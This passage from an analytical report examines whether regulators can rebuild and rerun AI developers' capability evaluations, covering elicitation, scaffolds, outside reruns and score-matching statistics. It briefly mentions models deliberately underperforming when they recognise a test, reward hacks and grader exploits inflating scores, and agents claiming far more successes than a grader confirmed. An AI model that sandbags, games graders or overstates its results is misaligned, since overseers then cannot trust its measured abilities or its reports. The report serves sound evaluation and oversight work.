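| Spurious | An easily fixed fault unrelated to the model's underlying ability | The agent finds the flaw, then waits for a user to approve the repair | Fix it, even if it first appears in the final test |
| Real | A limitation with no obvious fix | The agent misunderstands how the program checks passwords | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then accept what remains |
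| Trade-off | A fault whose fix may cause problems on other tasks | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it only on the development tasks |

Testers repeat the cycle until they have dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major types of failure. If new types keep emerging, they may stop once they have dealt with the five most important causes.

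They then run the test set. When a spurious failure appears, METR lets them fix the fault and run the task again, repair the attempt and let it continue, or count it as a success. This choice could make a rerun's score differ from the original. Suppose a developer's agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the testers count another 10 as successes because the agent only stopped to ask for approval. The developer reports 60%. A regulator who used the same scaffold but graded mechanically would get about 50%, although the agent performed equally well in both runs.

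METR also lists warning signs. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the testers may have fitted their scaffold too closely to the development tasks. If the total falls significantly after they discard or repeat attempts, they may be gaming the evaluation. At the end, they should read every test attempt that fell short of full marks, explain why, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

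Model reports contain little of this. The table is a rough judgement of what a reader would typically find.

| Step | What the report may mention | What usually leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a scaffold | The one that produced the score | The ones that testers tried and dropped, with their scores |
| Reading failed attempts | That testers did so | The failures and how testers classified them |
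| Making repairs | The final prompt and tools, in outline | The failure that led to each change |
| Deciding to stop | Nothing | The problems that testers knew about and left |
| Running the test set | The final score | Attempts that testers repaired, repeated or counted as successes |

A developer could record most of what is missing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document discarded settings, the reason for each change and its effect on the results. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also has researchers report experiments that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI, which describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", finds that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so even a complete history might be of limited use for the next model.

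### What better elicitation has achieved

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that no language model did very well on them. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on one category. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated that test with Meta's prompt, then ran the same model in their own agent.

| Attempts at each task | Meta's prompt | Google's agent |
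|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 71% |
| 10 | 12% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 100% |

Extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain. With Meta's prompt, even 20 attempts produced only partial solutions. The prompt made the model answer immediately, without reasoning first or being able to test its answer. Google's agent could reason at length, use the kind of tools human security researchers use, and check whether it had succeeded.

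With Meta's prompt, Glazunov and Brand got nearly the same low score as Meta. A regulator that stopped there would have confirmed Meta's result and missed almost everything the model could do. GPT-4 Turbo is OpenAI's model, so the case shows how much two outside teams can differ.

Some of the improvement took little effort. Google's agent solved 26% of the tasks within 20 attempts when running on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Glazunov and Brand noticed from the transcripts that smaller models failed to identify what the task required. After they added one sentence of explanation, the score rose to as much as 72%.

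Some of the gap between Google's agent and Meta's prompt was also spurious. On a harder category of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% with the agent and 42% with the prompt, with 20 attempts each and the same improved check for success. After the researchers removed an unintended shortcut from the tasks, the scores fell to 55% and 32%, reducing the agent's lead from 34 points to 23.

Other experiments from the same period found large effects. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) recounts that GPT-4o's reported success rate on a popular set of hacking challenges rose from at most 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). AISI cites research in which elicitation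 improved models about as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power.

Failure in one scaffold is also weak evidence that a model can't do a particular task. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading public scaffolds, all running GPT-4o on the same 300 programming problems. Only 52 problems were solved by all five, and even the best scaffold missed 37 that at least one of the others solved. Chance accounts for some of the difference, since a second run of the same scaffold would also solve a slightly different set.

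### Whether newer models need less help

All of those models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem to need less elaborate scaffolds. METR (2026) tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were limiting models' performance. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then compared their time horizons with earlier measurements. In those, Opus 4.5 had used the simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 had used Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

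METR found no significant difference for either model. It resampled the results many times to estimate the role of chance, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

This is good evidence that a regulator doesn't need a commercial product to test a model well. It is weaker evidence that an inexperienced team would do well, because METR has years of practice with simple scaffolds. The comparison also required some of that experience. METR looked for tasks on which the commercial agents did much worse, read the transcripts, and found that the scoring code had sometimes rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. A team that didn't check would have counted those answers as failures by the agents.

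Some recent models are less robust to changes in setup. GPT-6 Astra scored tens of points lower on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that discarded its reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that three scaffolds gave nearly the same results on one agent benchmark but more varied results on another.

Two hacking contests in March 2025 suggest why the evidence is so uneven. Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, invited teams to enter AI agents. In the first contest, a team that had spent about 500 hours on its agent solved 19 of 20 challenges, as did someone who had spent 17 hours and Palisade itself, using off-the-shelf Claude Code with a suitable prompt. The challenges were too easy to separate the best agents, and the entrants may have used different models, but spending 500 hours clearly brought no advantage in that contest.

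A week later, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges in a larger contest, and Palisade's Claude Code solved 5. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its setup to do.

Fixing the one fault that stops the model from working, such as a missing tool or discarded reasoning, therefore seems to raise a score much more than further refinement does. An inexperienced regulator may come close to the developer's scores on some tests and fall far short on others, so it can't correct for its inexperience by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

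### Whether outsiders have less skill

Outside evaluators often have less money, time and information than developers. The International Network expects them to be short of resources. METR sometimes skips a model because of limited capacity. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others in the same study.

Some tests may be beyond most outsiders. To measure the worst case, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. It asked outside experts to review the method rather than repeat the experiments, explaining that such work needs infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside major AI companies. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible for large training runs. A regulator that only has to prompt a model needs much less of both.

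Developers also know their models better than outside teams do. AISI considers regular technical discussions with a developer's staff, including about which elicitation techniques work, important for a good evaluation. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks those testing capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, so that they don't rely only on a stripped-down interface.

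Help from the developer narrows the gap in skill but makes the outside team less independent. METR based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's own assertions about elicitation and expected capabilities. A regulator can also lose its independence by accident if it improves its scaffold only until it matches the developer's score. It will then confirm that score even if the model could do much better.

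But developers do not always try harder than outsiders. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 (the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet). METR had already reached 0.51 with the same model on the same tasks, as Stein-Perlman points out in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24, a gain only a tenth as large as the difference between the two testers' scores. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but did not explain why.

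The security company XBOW reports a similar experience with GPT-5, whose cyber abilities OpenAI had found comparable to those of earlier models. De Moor and Ziegler write in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (2025) that switching to GPT-5 doubled the performance of XBOW's agent, which the company sells. XBOW used different tasks from OpenAI, so both results may be correct.

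Project Zero, METR and XBOW all had long experience with the kind of task they were testing, which may matter more than knowing the model. Developers also vary, and a Future of Life Institute comparison of eight companies' reports in 2025 found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation methods. The other five, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, may have done work that they didn't report, but a regulator has no particular reason to assume that its own work would be worse than theirs.

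Academic papers would be a misleading guide to how well a regulator could reproduce an evaluation. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times as large as the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a weaker model would understate what AI can do, but a regulator rerunning a test would avoid this problem by using the model named in the record.

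### Whether AI agents can supply the missing skill

AI agents can now do much of the work of elicitation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build scaffolds to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each builder could experiment on 5% of the questions, and the researchers then ran its finished scaffold on all 3,900.

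The best scaffold raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.91, and every combination of builder and coding tool the researchers tried improved the score. More capable builders did better, as did builders that reasoned for longer. A regulator without scaffold engineers could presumably get a decent first version the same way.

The best scaffolds achieved their gains by moving much of the reasoning into ordinary computer code, sending each type of question to its own procedure and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the builders found that fixed rules could exploit the way its questions were constructed. A high score there shows that the builder understood the benchmark, but GPT-5.4-mini may have contributed very little to the result. A regulator that let an unsupervised agent raise a score could therefore overstate the model's ability.

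The method may also help less with the models that most concern regulators. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model than GPT-5.4-mini, gained less from it. And when a regulator tests the most capable model available, there is no stronger model to build its scaffold.

Rebuilding a test from an incomplete record also requires finding out what the record omits, and AI agents are worse at this than people. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models had to build agents for a simulated business user and question that user about the requirements. Claude Opus 5, the best model, obtained 65% of the relevant information, compared with 83% for human builders. A regulator should probably let its own staff interview the developer's engineers.

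Experienced evaluators already divide the work between people and AI. AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to OpenAI's playbook. METR uses language models to search its transcripts for reward hacks, and human reviewers then check what the models flag.

METR's guidelines describe many spurious failures as faults that an attentive person could spot and correct without special knowledge of the subject. METR expected even GPT-4 to identify them accurately after some training. A regulator with modest expertise could therefore catch many of the faults that cause the largest losses by having agents read every failed attempt and people check a good sample.

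### Why a higher score is easier to interpret

A rerun that beats the developer's score leads to a firmer conclusion than one that falls short. Let C be the score that the model could reach under the rules of the test. Each team falls short of it by some amount u through under-elicitation and gains some amount s from spurious successes, such as reward hacks or leaked answers. The developer's score D and the regulator's score R are then:

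D = C − u_D + s_D

R = C − u_R + s_R

The regulator can read its own successful attempts and remove the spurious ones, which brings s_R close to zero. Leaving chance aside, the developer's shortfall is then:

u_D = (R − D) + u_R + s_D

Neither u_R nor s_D can be negative, so the developer's shortfall is at least as large as the difference between the scores. If the developer reported 30% and the regulator gets 45% under the same rules, the developer missed at least 15 percentage points of capability. This holds however skilled the regulator's team is, because a better team could only have found a larger shortfall.

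This reasoning fails if the regulator changed the rules, for example by allowing more tokens, because C then differs between the equations. The regulator also needs enough attempts to rule out luck.

If the regulator gets 15% instead, the difference is:

D − R = (u_R − u_D) + s_D

The regulator's elicitation may have been 15 points weaker than the developer's, the developer may have counted 15 points of spurious successes, or both may have happened to some degree. The equations also assume that both teams ran the same test on the same model. A wrong snapshot, a broken container or a missing line in the prompt could produce the same 15-point gap. The model may also have deliberately underperformed because it recognised a test, although GPT-5.5 showed little sign of this when Apollo Research gave it a motive, according to OpenAI's playbook.

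The regulator needs the developer's transcripts to choose between these explanations, because the two scores alone are not enough. It particularly needs transcripts of tasks that the developer's agent solved and the regulator's agent did not. If those solutions are genuine, the model has the ability and the regulator failed to bring it out. If they exploit the grader, the developer's score was too high.

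Until it has seen them, the regulator should base its safety decisions on the higher score, unless it has found a specific fault in that result. It should not relax a safeguard just because a less experienced team got a lower score.

### The Code's standards for evaluators

Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and minimises the risk of under-elicitation. They must match the elicitation that misusers can manage, as well as the scaffolds and tools that the model's ordinary users are likely to have. So a developer that sells a coding agent could hardly justify testing the model without one.

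Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires the team running the tests to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. Examples of suitable expertise in the Code are a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published evaluation method for the risk; or three years of work in the field.

The team must also have enough time, computing power, staff and engineering support. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. It mentions engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower a score. Under Appendix 3.5, developers must also give the outside evaluators they appoint adequate access, information, time and resources.

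These rules bind developers and do not set a minimum for the AI Office's own team. They are still a useful standard for judging a rerun. Some established evaluators report spending less time.

| Standard or evaluation | Time | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| The Code, for most risks and methods | At least 20 business days | Designing or adapting the test, debugging, running and analysis |
| METR's time-horizon evaluation | Typically at least 1–2 weeks | Setting up access, elicitation, about 1,000 attempts and review |
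| AISI, light testing | 1–2 weeks | Automated tests, quality checks and reporting |
| AISI, standard testing | 1–2 weeks | Elicitation tailored to the model and some testing by experts |
| AISI, elevated testing | Several weeks | Extensive testing by experts, sometimes with studies of human users |

METR's figures come from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In theory, METR's 1,000 or so attempts take about a day, but tasks and machines break and METR often has to restart them. AISI describes its three levels as a work in progress and an ideal.

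Both organisations can work quickly because their tests are ready before the model arrives. AISI also reviews a draft of the report in advance. A regulator that starts from a written record has to build its test first. In twenty business days, one engineer can work about 160 hours and three can work about 480, which is close to the number of hours the winning team in Palisade's contests had worked on its agent alone. The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit could probably rebuild a few important tests, but not every evaluation in every model report.

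Formal qualifications are also a poor measure of elicitation skill. Someone with a doctorate in virology and three years' experience of AI policy may never have repaired a scaffold. METR suggests a more direct check, applying the whole procedure to a reference model to see whether the score is in line with reasonable expectations. If a regulator's team gets the expected score with an older model, inexperience is a less likely explanation for a low score with the new one. Elicitation methods transfer poorly between models, so the reference model should be recent and preferably from the same developer.

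## How outside reruns have compared with developers' scores

A team's qualifications are a weak guide to whether it would get the developer's score, and past reruns are a better one. Many reruns exist for simple public tests, fewer for agent tests and hardly any for tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Public question sets

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with its own results. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers. Most of the published scores came from the developers' release papers, blog posts or model pages.

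| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed. The other seven comparisons used the developer's own score. That score was higher in six of them, but the average difference across the seven was only 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by sampling many answers to each question and submitting the most common one.

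Epoch AI's standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for the comparison to reveal it.

Choosing one model per developer also left out the clearest mismatch. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap after so many runs. Epoch AI believes the two tests used different settings, but it can't identify which ones differed because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature. The prompt is a plausible cause, since its wording mattered more for older models like this one.

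The grader could also explain the difference. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and under this rule one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI publishes its transcripts for GPQA-Diamond, so anyone can check whether Claude lost points this way. Explaining the 65% would also require Anthropic's transcripts.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It ran the weights on cloud GPUs with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including the temperature, top-p, system prompt and maximum length. It then reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out faults in its setup.

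In this published case, a government institute repeated a developer's test and got a matching score, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the questions, weights and recommended settings were all public. A match is also weaker evidence of a developer's honesty when the tester stops looking for faults after reaching the published score.

The match was little evidence of the model's abilities on other tests. V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's suite. It was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond (90% to 91%) and 16 points behind on PortBench, a private programming test (44% to 60%). CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it did not pick these tests to make the model look worse. Most of the contrast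 comes from using different tests, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek misreported its scores.

### Agent tests

CAISI did not expect the same agreement on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks. V4 Pro scored 74%, and CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. The same people tested the same model on GPQA-Diamond, so an institute that can match one published score may fall short of another simply because it has to build more of the second test itself.

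Epoch AI's scores show how much an outside result can depend on the tester's setup. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models, whose scores rose significantly. Because it changed all three at once, the new scores don't show how much each change contributed. Since the upgrade, its graph has shown only results from the new version by default.

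Anyone who had checked a developer's claims against Epoch AI's January scores would have relied on figures that Epoch AI, an experienced evaluator, was about to replace. Epoch AI numbers its versions and logs each change, so readers can at least see which setup produced a score.

Excluded tasks probably explain little of the disagreement on this benchmark. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later models. If the official leaderboard had left out Epoch AI's 16 tasks, GPT-5 mini would have scored 59.8% instead of 59.9%. Leaving them out could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, and only for a model that failed all 16 and solved everything else.

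Outside scores can be higher than the developer's. METR got more than twice Anthropic's score for the same Claude model on part of RE-Bench. The much-discussed gap for OpenAI's o3 is harder to use as evidence in either direction because the model had changed between the two tests.

Epoch AI concludes that many choices in a test seem unimportant on their own but can add up to a score that differs substantially from the developer's. For open models, its testers have to try different hosts until they can replicate known scores, which is one of the main reasons these evaluations take so long. A regulator testing an unreleased model might have no known score to aim for except the one in dispute.

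### Government teams running the same tests

Several governments have had their testers run the same tests in parallel. These exercises show whether competent teams' results agree, though they don't involve a developer's score.

In October and November 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results. It was published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model at first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same examples.

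The teams' experts met every week and documented their choices of settings and prompts, but they still had to share their code and output logs and read the transcripts together to find the cause of the gap. Their programs extracted the answers differently and allowed different numbers of tokens for reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

This is probably the most useful result for a regulator who has only a written record. The test was about as simple as evaluations get, yet the scores from three government teams in regular contact still differed by 6.5 points. Both causes could have been described in a sentence or two, so a more complete record might have prevented the gap. But the teams didn't know which details were missing until they saw each other's code and logs.

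The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Team | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed, after extra work on the prompt | 82.7 |

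This 9.4-point spread arose because the US team had put more effort into its prompt, not because of a bug, and each figure is a legitimate score for the model. If a developer had reported 82.7 and described its method as "zero-shot" (without worked examples), a regulator following that description could have got the UK's 73.3.

The network's third exercise moved on to agents. The EU's AI Office, AISI and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The AI Office is the regulator most likely to need a rerun, and it now has some practice. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of hacking challenges.

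This time the teams first agreed on a baseline: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running shell commands and Python. Each team then varied different settings, one at a time. The exercise therefore measured the effect of settings and was not designed to show how much the teams' results would have differed without an agreed baseline.

Most of the changes mattered less than the testers expected. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. On the harder set, Model E solved only about 10% of the challenges at the baseline, and extra tokens help little when an agent lacks a workable approach. These results may not apply to stronger models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which kept improving with far larger token budgets.

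Faults in the environment were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py". In another, the agent had to download a file that its machine couldn't reach, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that task every time.

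If several teams use the same faulty environment, they will agree on a score that is too low. A team that rebuilt the task from a description might well have named the file correctly.

The write-up of the exercise also contains an error that could mislead someone planning a rerun. Seah and colleagues report in their results that higher temperatures hurt Model E but not Model F. Model E's average score on the easier set fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Their summary of key findings swaps the two models. The detailed figures make it fairly clear that the summary is wrong, but someone working from the summary alone would have been careful about temperature for the wrong model.

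### Rebuilding published research from text

Attempts to reproduce research papers provide much more evidence about what happens when a second team has only a description. Reproducing a paper differs from rerunning an evaluation, but both require writing a program from someone else's description.

In the largest early study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff worked alone to implement the methods of 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Of the 255 papers, 162 (64%) met this standard, one of them after four and a half years of intermittent work.

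Raff was more likely to reproduce papers that specified their hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) and papers with more tables. Raff suspects that tables help because they give exact numbers to aim for. Papers with more equations per page were less likely to be reproduced. Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a cluster of computers, despite having access to one.

The most striking difference was between papers whose authors answered questions and papers whose authors didn't. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 for which he received a reply, but only 1 of the other 24. The replies may not explain the whole gap, since authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers, and a reply may encourage the person asking to persist. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a regulator gains a great deal from being able to question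 the developer's engineers.

More recent studies give this work to AI agents. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21% on average. Researchers who had PhDs or were studying for them did better on a subset of the papers. Agents have improved a lot since, so these results are now an early baseline.

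*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to measuring how much harder a result is to reproduce when the program is missing. The researchers gave agents 100 papers from a 2025 conference, along with any materials their authors had released. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce one result to within a margin the researchers had set in advance.

| What the authors had released | Papers | Results reproduced by the best agent |
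|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The three groups contain different papers, so some of the drop may have other causes. For example, authors who release no code may also describe their methods less carefully. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and ran each agent only once on each paper. The strongest current agents would probably do better in every row, though not necessarily by the same amount.

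The agents' most common mistake, which anyone rebuilding a test could also make, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of 400 runs. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before spending computing time on it. Agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the grader, another AI model that examined the logs and outputs, confirmed only 73.

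In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but still missed the target. No human had reproduced the papers on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a subtle error or whether chance and different hardware caused the miss. A regulator whose score differed from the developer's would often face the same uncertainty.

Agents do much better in the social sciences. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the original data for 48 papers, a description of each paper's methods and blank copies of its tables. The agents did not see the original code or results. The best one, GPT-5.4 in a scaffold called OpenCode, produced 86% of the coefficients it was asked for. Of those, 91% had the right sign, compared with 68% from always guessing "positive", and over 80% were within 1.96 of the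 original standard errors from the published coefficient.

This task was easier than a regulator's because the agents had the original data, which puts them in Gundersen's category of text and data (R3) instead of text alone (R1), and because a regression on fixed data gives the same answer every time. Human researchers had also already confirmed that the authors' own code reproduced the results of all 48 papers. Even so, no agent earned the top grade, which required numbers within 2% of the originals, on more than about a fifth of the papers.

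Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of the differences to papers that described their code incompletely or incorrectly. An AI model made these attributions, and human reviewers confirmed only 33 of 49, so the ranking of causes is tentative, but the individual examples are convincing. One paper never mentioned the number that identified Democrats in its data. One agent assumed it was 100, and another correctly assumed 200. With gaps like this, a rerun may match the original only because of a lucky guess.

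The same description can also lead one system to different results. Kohler and colleagues had two agents repeat their work on 20 papers, and 25–32% of the coefficients compared between runs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Independent teams disagree too. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 conference papers. They fully reproduced 266, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242. A second rebuild might therefore give a regulator a different answer from the first.

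### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Outside reruns are least documented for the tests regulators care about most, those of dangerous capabilities. There appears to be no public case in which outsiders rebuilt a frontier developer's private test of this kind from its documentation alone and then compared the scores. A government may have done so in confidence, and a small trial could easily have gone unnoticed.

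In all of the closest public cases, the second team had access to the tasks and didn't have to work out what they were from a model report. Google's Project Zero repeated a test that Meta had published, METR had created RE-Bench itself, and SecureBio owned the virology questions that it and OpenAI both used.

Outside testers mostly run their own tests instead of rerunning the developer's. AISI considers checking companies' claims one of the main benefits of independent evaluation, though it thinks the science is too immature for outsiders to certify a system as safe. A separate test may reveal a danger the developer missed, but it can't show whether the developer scored its own test correctly.

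Secrecy about the tasks is the other obvious reason for the gap. The AI Office has also had only a few months to use its new powers.

The agreement on GPQA-Diamond is therefore a poor guide to how a rerun of a dangerous-capability test would turn out. Those tests are more like the papers without code in the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, although a regulator, unlike the agents, could ask the authors questions.

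The network's members could gather better evidence without waiting for a developer. One institute could describe one of its own cyber tests in about as much detail as a typical model report gives, and a second could rebuild the test from that description and run it on the same open model. The two could then share their code and logs, as the three teams did in 2024, and identify which missing details had changed the score.

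## Deciding whether a rerun matches the original

Two runs of the same evaluation rarely give exactly the same score, so a regulator needs a rule for how much difference to accept. Official guidance offers little help in setting one. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "consistent" results but doesn't specify how close the scores must be. The guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not cover how to interpret results.

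An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A developer reports that its model solved 124 of 200 tasks, or 62%. A regulator reruns the evaluation on the same tasks, with one attempt at each, and the model solves 108, or 54%, which is 8 percentage points lower.

### Comparing the two totals

The most familiar approach is to ask whether chance alone could produce such a gap. It uses the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies by chance. For a score p on n tasks, the formula is:

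SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 3.43 points for the developer's score and 3.52 for the regulator's. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.43² + 3.52²), or about 4.9 points. The 8-point gap is 1.63 times that. If the model's true score were the same in both runs, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time (p ≈ 0.10). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this probability is below 5%, so this difference is not significant.

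Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that an analyst can make this comparison even if the two teams reported only their scores and standard errors. A regulator with only the written record can therefore use it.

Calibration laboratories often compare their measurements with a similar figure, the E_n score. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a 2024 leaflet for laboratories, describes it as the difference between two results divided by their combined expanded uncertainty:

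E_n = (D − R) / √(U_D² + U_R²)

D is the developer's score and R is the regulator's. Each U is a score's expanded uncertainty, here twice its standard error, so the interval of ±U around the score covers the true value about 95% of the time. The example gives 8 / √(6.9² + 7.0²), or about 0.81. The international standard for such comparisons accepts any result between −1 and 1, so the rerun passes.

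Under both methods, a rerun passes more easily when the test has fewer tasks. If each side had run only 50 tasks and got the same percentages, E_n would be 0.41. With 800 tasks it would be 1.63, and the rerun would fail. A regulator that increased its stated uncertainty because it doubted its own scaffold would also find it easier to declare a match. These methods suit laboratories that want to know whether their stated uncertainties are realistic, but they are a poor way to establish that a developer's score is right.

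### Showing that two scores are close

Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* that "not significantly different" does not mean "equivalent". An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The regulator first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference it will still treat as no difference. It then assumes that the true gap is at least that large unless the data show otherwise.

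The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. In practice, the regulator calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. In the example, the interval is 8 ± 1.645 × 4.92, or about 0 to 16 points. With a margin of 5 points, the interval would have to lie between −5 and 5, so the regulator has not shown that the scores are equivalent.

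A rerun of 200 tasks could not have confirmed the developer's 62% by this method. Even if both sides had scored exactly 62%, the interval for the difference would have run from −8 to 8 points. When the interval is calculated from the totals, 200 tasks are too few to show equivalence within 5 points unless both scores are below about 10% or above about 90%, where scores vary less by chance.

The choice of margin can determine whether a rerun counts as a match. In a comparison on 635 rules, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a 5-point margin in advance and could not show that its system was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6, though a 7-point margin would have been enough. It therefore reported near-parity instead of a match. In the invented example, the smallest margin that would show equivalence is just over 16 points, and few people would accept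 a margin that wide as evidence of a match.

A difference can also be real but too small to matter, so a regulator needs to know both whether there is a difference and whether it is large enough to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points to compare models' scores in the two languages. Four models had significant differences of up to 4.8 points, well inside the margin, and the paper calls these differences "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

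### Comparing the runs task by task

Suppose the developer now hands over its result for every task.

| | Regulator's run solved it | Regulator's run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run solved it | 100 | 24 |
| Developer's run failed | 8 | 68 |

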